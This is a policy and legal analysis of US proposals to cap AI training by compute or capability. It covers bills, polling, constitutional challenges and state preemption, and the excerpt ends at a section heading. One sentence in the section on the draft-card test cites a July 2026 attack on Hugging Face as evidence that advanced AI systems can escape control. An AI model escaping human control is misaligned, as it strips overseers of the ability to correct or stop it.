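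As of June 2026, the U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, had seen no action since its referral to committee on 29 September 2025, and Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have cosponsored it. The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, but a developer that complied with the testing programme could train at any scale. Republican support for the bill is therefore evidence of support for testing, and a senator could cosponsor it precisely because it leaves the question of a ban for later.

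Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a House bill that comes closer to a prohibition. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a developer to slow or shut down an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Such an order would work like a capability ceiling for a single system, but it would apply only after officials had identified the danger, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid the system in advance.

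Sanders' own earlier bill, S. 4214, would impose a moratorium on new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). He introduced it on 25 March 2026, and it also went to the Commerce Committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, which has nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez).

The moratorium is structured as a conditional pause, but it leaves existing computers running. The cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for 20 training runs at the Sanders-Casar limit of 10^25. A construction ban would therefore slow the growth of training runs without capping their size. Its main effect on a ceiling may be political, because companies that want new data centres would have a reason to accept some AI law. They would, however,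 lobby for the mildest law that ended the moratorium.

Restrictions on data centres have already become law in many places. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centre development in the November elections. Sanders called the results "an unmistakable message". They are less clear as evidence of support for a ceiling on training, because opponents of data centres also object to higher electricity bills, noise and other local effects, as Tom's Hardware points out. A voter could support all of those measures and still accept companies training the same models elsewhere.

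### State laws and the British campaign

California, New York and the European Union have completed all six steps for compute thresholds, but those thresholds only trigger duties. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have imposed duties on developers of large models without setting a ceiling.

In Britain, ControlAI has asked members of both Houses of Parliament to back a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and more than 100 had done so by December 2025. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but a law with testing duties like the EU's would satisfy the statement. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September 2026. Its recommendation does not put a bill before Parliament, and the government does not have to accept it.

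### What the polls measure

In his December speech, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Sanders said that 81% of Americans think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI. That figure suggests that people want action, but those who want labels on AI-generated pictures could give the same answer as those who want to ban superintelligence.

A Politico poll comes closer to the bill's purpose. About two in three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, Giella reports. But someone who fears extinction might still oppose a pause in the United States alone and prefer testing, a treaty with China or a guaranteed off switch.

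The strongest support is for the off switch. The Office of Rep. Lieu cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, favoured requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The sponsors chose this result to promote their own bill, and such a requirement is easy to support for anyone who does not have to build it. Still, the poll's bipartisan support is consistent with Congress, where shutdown and testing bills have attracted Republicans as well as Democrats.

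Giella reports that Gallup found 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, with nearly half of all Americans strongly opposed. In a survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times reports that Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

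None of these figures measures support for the Sanders-Casar bill. A useful poll would have separate questions on the permanent ban and the pause, since a person could easily support one and reject the other. It would also need to mention the drawbacks, such as a wait of perhaps several years for new large models, and include a question on whether people would still want the pause if China did not join. Legislators will hear those objections in any hearing, so support that remains after people hear them is a better guide to how a vote might go.

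## Would the US Constitution allow Congress to cap AI training?

If Congress capped AI training, AI companies would almost certainly sue. No court has ruled on a law that caps training compute or forbids a level of capability, because no such law has taken effect. Lawyers would have to argue from cases about home-grown marijuana, encryption software and building moratoria. Those cases suggest that a cap set at a fixed number of operations would probably survive. A criminal ban on systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" would be more likely to be struck down, mostly because of its wording.

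*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines many of these challenges for a law similar to a ceiling, one that requires developers to get government permission to train or release a model. MIRI's web page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the analysis as a starting point because the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise.

### Congress's power over commerce

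Congress can legislate only under a power that the Constitution gives it. For a ceiling on AI training, that would be the power to regulate commerce among the states. A challenger would cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a federal ban on having guns near schools. The Court reasoned that possessing a gun is not an economic activity and that the statute did not require prosecutors to show any link to interstate trade. The challenger would argue by analogy that a company that trains a model in its own building in Texas, purely for its own use, has not traded with anyone.

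Most of the answer is in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), which concerned two Californian patients who used marijuana that they or their carers had grown at home, as state law allowed. Nobody sold it, and it never left the state. The Supreme Court still upheld the federal ban by six votes to three, because home growing across the country could affect the national market that Congress was trying to suppress. The decision built on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), about a farmer who grew wheat for use on his own farm. Even an economist who hopes the courts will block AI regulation accepts, in Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS*, that *Wickard* leaves little room to argue that such regulation exceeds the commerce power.

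A frontier training run has far more to do with interstate commerce than the homegrown marijuana that the Supreme Court let Congress ban in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). The developer buys chips made in Taiwan, collects text from all over the world and usually sells access in every state. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices said the commerce power does not let Congress make people buy health insurance, but that limit does not help developers because a ceiling forbids an activity rather than compelling one.

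Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by limiting the offence to training that uses equipment or data from another state or country. It amended the gun law in a similar way after *Lopez*, and lower courts have upheld the new version. The challenge is weak against both compute and capability ceilings, since both regulate the same economic activity.

### Is training a model speech?

The First Amendment bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". The Bet On It post argues that the main product of language models is words, so almost all AI regulation is illegal. A commenter replied that at most the *output* is speech, while most proposed rules concern conduct. A ceiling would limit training, before the model produces any output for people to read, so developers would have to show either that training is itself expressive or that limiting it burdens the speech of finished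 models.

To support the first claim, they would start with three cases about source code, the human-readable form of a program. In the 1990s, Americans needed a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a student. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding precedent. The government also relaxed its export rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also treated source code as protected speech, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program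 that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

All three cases were about people who wanted to share code. Under a compute ceiling, a company could still publish its training code, teach it and print it in a book, but could not run it for more than, say, 10^25 operations.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's weights, the parameters that training produces. Engineers read and discuss the algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They compare the two to the plans of a skyscraper, which can express an architect's ideas even though the government can regulate the lift shafts and fire exits. The strongest objection, which they raise themselves, is that a language model's function is to produce expression, so its functional and expressive parts are harder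 to separate than a building's.

Developers could cite broader language in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 and wrote that creating and spreading information is speech. A developer could argue that training creates and spreads information, since it turns a body of text into something that can answer questions about it. But Vermont had let others use the same records, so its law disfavoured a particular group of speakers and their message. A limit on training operations would apply equally whether a model was trained on poetry or protein sequences. The Court also accepted that ordinary rules for commerce and conduct may burden speech incidentally.

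*Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) may be a better precedent for developers. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink used in publications but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large publishers paid. The Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press, and a handful of newspapers within the press. A ceiling of 10^25 operations would also restrict an input and affect only the largest producers. The government would reply that Minnesota could have raised the same money with a general tax, whereas the scale of AI training is the suspected source of danger. That reply depends on evidence that scale creates danger, which is stronger for some capabilities than for others.

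### Recent rulings on AI and speech

Courts have not yet decided whether a model's output is speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reports that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and that the parties then settled. He argues that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls the court's decision contrary to "law and logic". Columbia Journalism Review cites the opposing argument that a model stitches words together by probability, with no intention to communicate, and reports that several lawyers and scholars reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. Lensing (2026), in *Silicon Speech*, recounts that three First Amendment experts were still debating the question at Vanderbilt Law School in November 2026.

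Mark and Scher take a position between the two. They expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to write, much as they protect text written with other tools, but not to give the model rights of its own. They also note that the First Amendment protects listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail.

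Even if the First Amendment fully protected model output, that would not settle whether Congress could cap training, because existing models could keep answering questions and users would lose only the output of models not yet built. Developers could respond that a limit on the size of new printing presses would burden newspapers even if every old press kept running. This is a fair point, but it would only require a court to weigh the burden against the government's reasons.

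One recent case does concern the regulation of training. California requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or synthetic material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and is an indirect attempt to influence its models' outputs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal found the law probably valid as a rule about information for consumers, and saw nothing in its text aimed at the models' outputs. LawAI reports that xAI has appealed and that the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win.

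A duty to disclose is much milder than a ban, so the ruling does little to show that Congress may forbid training. A developer could reuse xAI's second argument to challenge a ceiling, but it would be less convincing there, because a rule about data sources could plausibly push a model towards certain opinions, while a limit on the number of operations has no obvious connection with any opinion.

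### The draft-card test

If a court decided that a ceiling burdens speech incidentally, it would probably apply *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had punished him for destroying the card, whatever he meant by it. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, from an American free-speech organisation, sets out the resulting test. A regulation of this kind is valid if

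1. it is within the government's constitutional power;
2. it furthers an important or substantial interest;
3. that interest is unrelated to suppressing free expression;
4. the incidental restriction on speech is no greater than the interest requires.

The commerce power satisfies the first condition. Preventing an AI from killing large numbers of people is clearly an important interest, but the second condition also requires evidence. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court said that the government must show that the harms are real and not merely conjectural, and that its rule will reduce them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would help the government show that advanced systems can escape control, but not that danger begins at 10^25 operations. Developers would point out that the public already uses models trained with far more compute.

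A compute ceiling easily meets the third condition. A capability ceiling also meets it if the forbidden ability is breaking into computer networks, but less clearly if the ability is persuasion. A law that bans a system because it would be too persuasive targets the effect of words on listeners, and courts normally apply their strictest test to such laws. The wording in the 3 September summary of the Sanders-Casar bill would be vulnerable here, because "undermining" the US government could include propaganda. FIRE adds that one AI system can switch between communicating and acting, so Congress cannot solve the problem by classifying whole systems as one or the other.

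On the fourth condition, developers would argue that tests and licences protect the public while restricting speech less. The government would answer that tests can miss abilities and may come too late. It would not have to prove that a ceiling is the least restrictive option, because *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) requires only that a rule of this kind serve a government aim that would be served less well without it, and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A pause that stopped even a translation model at 10^25 would be harder to defend on this point than a ceiling high enough to affect only the most powerful systems.

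### How far national security helps

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows that a court may defer heavily to Congress's predictions about national security. The statute effectively banned the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and unanimously upheld the law under a test much like the one in *O'Brien*. They relied on Congress's prediction that China could obtain data about some 170 million American users. Supporters of a ceiling need this kind of deference because the harm they fear has not happened.

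The Court stressed that this precedent was narrow and depended on TikTok's scale and on the control a foreign adversary could exercise over it. TikTok could also keep operating under a new owner. A ceiling would apply to American companies with no foreign owner, and selling the company would not make a run above the ceiling legal. Congress would need to hold hearings and make findings to build its own record of why very large runs are dangerous.

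Courts may also refuse to defer if the evidence shows that officials had another motive. In 2026 the Defense Secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. In a parallel case, the D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the label, citing deference to military decisions during a conflict with Iran, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. Neither case decides whether a model is speech,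 but they suggest that an industry-wide ceiling is legally safer than one that officials can aim at a company they dislike.

### Restrictions on research and licences

Free speech is a much more serious obstacle to limits on research, such as those in the MIRI treaty. Mark and Scher conclude that secrecy rules for AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban imposed before publication. Courts presume that such bans are invalid unless the government shows that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

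A ban on publishing papers about how to train a model with, say, 20% less compute would probably fail in court, because such a paper is a less immediate danger than a description of a bomb. Yet these efficiency gains are what make a compute ceiling less effective over time. Congress would have a better chance if it banned certain large experiments and let researchers publish what they already know.

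Licences raise a milder form of the same problem. If training or releasing a model counts as speech, requiring approval first is a restraint on it. Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to survive as an "administrative" restraint if it has proper procedures. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, those include a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. The Sanders-Casar pause would have trouble meeting that standard because no developer could get a decision while it lasted. The government would have to defend it as a general ban on conduct rather than as a licensing scheme.

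### Stranded data centres

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If a developer won a takings claim against a ceiling on AI training, taxpayers could owe it a large sum, but the ceiling would normally stay in force.

*Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the obvious comparison for a conditional pause. Regional planners halted building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the water. Landowners argued that even a temporary total ban on building automatically entitled them to compensation. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, preferring to consider all the circumstances, though it added that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism. An AI pause would also allow time to write rules, and one of 30 months would be about as long. But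 the Tahoe planners were already at work when their moratorium began, whereas the Sanders-Casar pause would start before the department existed and has no final date.

Courts assess most such claims with three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of what the government did. Take a company that spent $10 billion on a data centre for frontier training and finds that, after a ceiling, it is worth $6 billion for running existing models and training smaller ones:

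loss = 1 − (6 ÷ 10) = 40%

That loss is probably not enough to require compensation. In *Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993), the Court cited earlier cases in which it had denied compensation for losses of about 75% and 92.5%. The second factor is the owner's expectations when it invested, so a company that broke ground in 2022 has a better claim than one that broke ground in late 2026, when a bill for a pause was already before Congress. The third factor, the character of the government's action, favours the government because a ceiling is a general safety rule that leaves the building and chips with their owner.

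A pure capability ceiling harms data centre owners even less, since they can use every chip at full speed for anything except building the forbidden system. Either way, the claim is weak unless a pause lasts for years or leaves specialised equipment with almost no lawful use.

### Ordered destruction

A company that builds a superintelligence after Congress has banned it would have little claim to compensation when officials delete it, just as a drug dealer has none for seized heroin. Compensation is a harder question if the model was lawful when the company trained it. The Sanders-Casar bill seems to allow continued use of finished models, but the ban on possession in Miotti's draft treaty would not.

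The government would rely on *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). In that case, Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedar trees because they carried a disease that was killing apple trees nearby. The Supreme Court held that the state could sacrifice one kind of property to save another without paying for the trees. The argument against paying would be even stronger for a model that threatens human life, if the threat is real. Owners would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, in that case raisins, just as when it takes land.

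A federal ban on bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, suggests how courts might treat an order to delete existing AI models. In 2018 the government told owners to destroy or surrender the devices. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit refused compensation, but on the narrow ground that an older statute on machine guns had limited the owners' rights from the start. No such statute covers AI models. A company ordered to delete a lawful model worth billions would therefore have a fairly strong claim to compensation, unless the government could show that the model was dangerous. Congress could reduce the risk of such claims succeeding by letting owners keep existing models under guard, or prepare for them by setting aside money to compensate owners.

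### Vagueness, when prison follows

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the federal government from taking anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. A criminal statute must therefore let ordinary people know what it forbids, and must not leave prosecutors free to decide what counts as a crime. Mark and Scher discuss due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies to the states, but the principles are largely the same.

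*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how a court could strike down a capability ceiling for vagueness. A federal law lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court struck down this clause because judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined typical version of the crime and had no guide to how much risk was enough. A ban on AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance" in "most domains" has similar gaps, because it doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with or which domains count.

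Prosecutors could reasonably cite *Nash v. United States* (1913), which upheld criminal penalties for restraining trade. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote there that people's fate often depends on estimating some matter of degree correctly. In *Johnson*, the Court also accepted that juries can apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, and a jury could likewise examine an actual AI system. But this helps less before training, when the developer has to decide whether to go ahead and, like the judges in *Johnson*, has only an imagined case to assess. A company that openly sets out to build an AI better than all experts at everything would still struggle to challenge the law as vague, because under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), someone whose conduct a statute clearly covers cannot object that it is vague for others.

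An intent requirement would help a cap survive a vagueness challenge. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that exposed doctors to criminal penalties if they misjudged whether a fetus "may be viable", partly because a doctor could break it in good faith. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it said that a knowledge requirement can reduce vagueness and that businesses can be expected to ask officials what a rule means. Congress could therefore reserve prison for people who knew that their system had passed specified tests, and let developers ask the regulator for a ruling in advance. Adding only the word "knowingly" would help less, because nobody can know that a system meets a definition whose meaning is uncertain.

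A compute ceiling is mostly safe from a vagueness challenge. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls training compute "objective and quantifiable". Errors in measuring it can make a violation harder to prove, but they don't make the law vague. The Court drew that distinction in *United States v. Williams* (2008), where it said that a statute is not vague because the incriminating fact may be difficult to prove, but because of "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is".

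Counting rules are the exception. If an act sets a ceiling of 10^25 operations without addressing distillation, the student model in the earlier example could count as 9 × 10^24 operations, which is under the ceiling, or 1.09 × 10^26, which is over it. The uncertainty here is about which fact matters. A judge would probably resolve the ambiguity in the defendant's favor and leave the rest of the ceiling intact. Congress can avoid the problem by putting the counting rules in the act.

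A licensing system would also have to follow fair procedures. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk small, but advise lawmakers to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that has spent six months on an approved training run has a much stronger claim to a hearing before the government stops the run than a company that has only applied for approval.

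### When an agency moves the number

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress cannot simply hand it to an agency, but the courts have allowed broad delegation. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission set charges on telecommunications companies to subsidise access to phone and internet services. The Court found it sufficient that Congress had made clear the general policy and the limits of the commission's power.

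Letting an agency adjust a ceiling is a more serious delegation, because changing the number changes what counts as a crime. *Touby v. United States* (1991) is reassuring for supporters of a ceiling. Congress had let the Attorney General ban a new drug for up to 18 months if this was necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The defendants argued that Congress must give agencies more precise instructions when violations can lead to prison. The Court did not decide whether they were right, because the statute's conditions were specific enough even by that stricter standard.

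An AI statute could follow the drug law by letting the department lower the ceiling to no less than 10^24 operations. The department would first have to publish findings that a smaller run could now produce a listed ability, and the new ceiling would apply only to runs that start after the change. An instruction simply to adjust the threshold every year would be easier to challenge in court, since officials could move it in either direction for any reason. The three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* wanted stricter limits on delegation, so precise drafting would also protect the act if the Court's membership changed.

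Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress could not give a single chamber the power to veto changes to the ceiling. Congress had let the Attorney General allow certain immigrants to stay, but reserved the right for either chamber to cancel his decision. The Court struck this down because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. If a statute made reductions in the ceiling take effect unless Congress objected, Congress could therefore object only by passing a new law, probably over a veto by the president whose department had proposed the reduction. Congress may still require officials to report to it and wait, as the old computer export controls did. It may also require that Congress enact each change, which is how the similar clause in S. 2938 would have to work.

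### Why a cap from Congress is safer

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a rarely invoked provision of an old statute to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. An official who capped AI training under an existing law on export controls or emergencies would face the same objection, because the industry is enormous and none of those laws mentions a limit on training.

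Aguirre's plan to begin with a presidential order is especially vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that a statute on international economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. A president who cited national security to stop domestic training runs would need considerably more statutory authority than either president had.

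The government came close to testing these limits in June 2026. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, the Commerce Secretary had written to the company that it needed permission to export either model or make it available to any foreigner.

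Legion, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, asked a court to set the directive aside (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). It dropped the case after the government withdrew the directive (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the courts never ruled on how far export law reaches. Anthropic objected to the process. It said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute that is transparent, fair and clear.

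An act that fixes the ceiling in its text avoids the major questions doctrine because Congress has made the decision itself. The next safest option is an act that expressly lets a new department set and move the ceiling. Mark and Scher likewise conclude that agencies will need new legislation before they can control frontier training. That legislation should also say who defines superintelligence. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges do not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress does not clearly give the department power to define the term, a court will decide what it means.

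The table rates how likely each challenge is to succeed, judging from these neighbouring cases.

| Challenge | Compute ceiling | Capability ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress lacks power over commerce | Weak | Weak |
| Free speech: limits on training | Weak to moderate; better for developers if the number is low and the evidence thin | Moderate; strong if the ban covers persuasion |
| Free speech: bans on publishing research | Strong | Strong |
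| Compensation for a pause or stranded data centres | Weak; moderate if a pause lasts for years | Weak |
| Compensation for destroying lawful models | Moderate to strong | Moderate; weak if the model is demonstrably dangerous |
| Vagueness, with prison as the penalty | Weak if the act contains the counting rules | Strong for "most domains"; moderate with named tests and an intent requirement |
| Delegation to an agency, with stated criteria and limits | Weak | Weak to moderate |
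| Major questions: ceiling written by Congress | Very weak | Very weak |
| Major questions: ceiling set by officials under an older statute | Strong | Strong |

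## Could a US state or another country enact a ceiling?

American states have a general power to legislate for public health and safety, so they need no special authority to cap AI training. Developers could bring much the same free-speech, property and vagueness claims against a state as against Congress. They could also argue that the ceiling burdens trade with other states, that federal law overrides it, or that it violates a state's own "right to compute". Outside the United States, the British Parliament has the most freedom to enact a ceiling, while a member state of the European Union has very little.

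### What a case about pork allows

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not favour their own businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this implied limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians import nearly all their pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. All nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws that affect business in other states. By five votes to four, the Court also dismissed a claim under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its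 burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

If Oregon banned training runs above 10^25 operations inside its borders, the ban would very likely survive a court challenge, because it would treat Oregon's companies and everyone else's alike and wouldn't require anyone to change what they do in another state. But a developer could avoid it by renting chips in Nevada. Oregon could extend the ban to engineers who direct a distant run from an office in Portland. That would still be defensible because the engineers work in Oregon, but the company could move them too.

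A California ban on selling any model trained above 10^25 operations, wherever the training took place, would resemble the pork law. A developer could still train the model in Texas and sell it to Texans, but would lose its Californian customers unless it offered them one trained with less compute.

The sales ban is probably valid, but *Ross* supports it less than the result suggests. Six justices kept the *Pike* balancing test, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because one of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh economic costs against the moral benefit of treating pigs better. Judges are more used to weighing costs against safety, as in *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), where the Court struck down Iowa's ban on certain long lorries because the state had little evidence they were more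 dangerous than shorter ones.

California would therefore need evidence that its sales ban makes Californians safer. Developers would argue that a superintelligence trained in Texas could harm Californians even if no one sells it in California. The state's best answer is that losing such a large market would discourage companies from building the model at all. But the more California relies on that answer, the more its law looks like an attempt to control training in Texas.

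A state would exceed its authority if it forbade any company that does business there from training large models anywhere. That law would cover a model that a company trained and sold only in Texas, and under *Ross* courts can still strike down direct regulation of transactions that have no connection with the state.

### The executive order of December 2025

Congress can override state laws by statute (preemption). As of early December 2026, it has not done so for AI, but the Trump administration has tried to achieve some of the same effect without Congress.

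Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order cannot itself invalidate a state ceiling. The task force would have to persuade a court that the ceiling violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute.

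The order also lists kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that one of them is regulation of "AI compute and data center infrastructure". A state could argue that a compute ceiling fits those words, although they more naturally describe rules about buildings, power and water.

So far, federal pressure has mattered more than court rulings. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers that train models above 10^26 operations to take safety measures such as reporting incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court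 had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The White House would surely oppose a state ban on training, since it opposed even a reporting bill from a Republican in a Republican state.

### The Great American AI Act and its successor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Section 121 would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The bar would end three years after enactment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

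Oregon's hypothetical ban on training would clearly be barred. California's sales ban might not be, because Section 121 leaves states free to regulate how companies distribute and offer AI. Developers would cite *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) against it. In that case, a federal act stopped states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, but California banned the sale of meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had handled in ways the state prohibited. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal act overrode the sales ban too, because otherwise a state could regulate any slaughterhouse by banning its products. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a sales ban that depends on how much compute went into training.

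Obernolte and Trahan turned only one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its preemption clause differs considerably from the draft's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Unlike the draft's clause, this one has no end date.

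None of the three areas plainly includes a flat ban on training above a set number of operations. But the second includes any requirement to obtain approval as a condition of training, if it relates to catastrophic risk. A state might therefore be able to forbid a training run but not to require approval for it, an odd result that the sponsors probably did not intend. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at safety statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois, none of which contains a ceiling.

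Developers could also argue that a flat state ban would interfere with Congress's choice to use case-by-case orders. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a particular model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time once the order is final. Courts sometimes find an implied conflict of this kind. The state would reply that Congress had listed the areas it wanted to take over and left this one out.

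The clause may change again. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might proceed without him. A ceiling should count as more protective than a reporting duty, but "more protective" would still have to be defined.

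The table applies each text to the two imagined state laws.

| Source of the obstacle | Ban on training inside the state | Ban on selling models trained above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dormant Commerce Clause | Very likely valid | Probably valid, with evidence of a safety benefit |
| Executive Order 14365 | Valid, but the state risks a lawsuit and lost broadband money | The same |
| June 2026 draft | Overridden for three years | Disputed |
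| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Not clearly overridden | Not clearly overridden |
| Trahan's November outline | Survives if it is "more protective" | The same |

Neither version is close to becoming law. House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass the summer's AI bill, H.R. 9925, before Democrats take over the House on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If they fail, the bill lapses. Broad preemption has also fared badly in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

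### The right to compute

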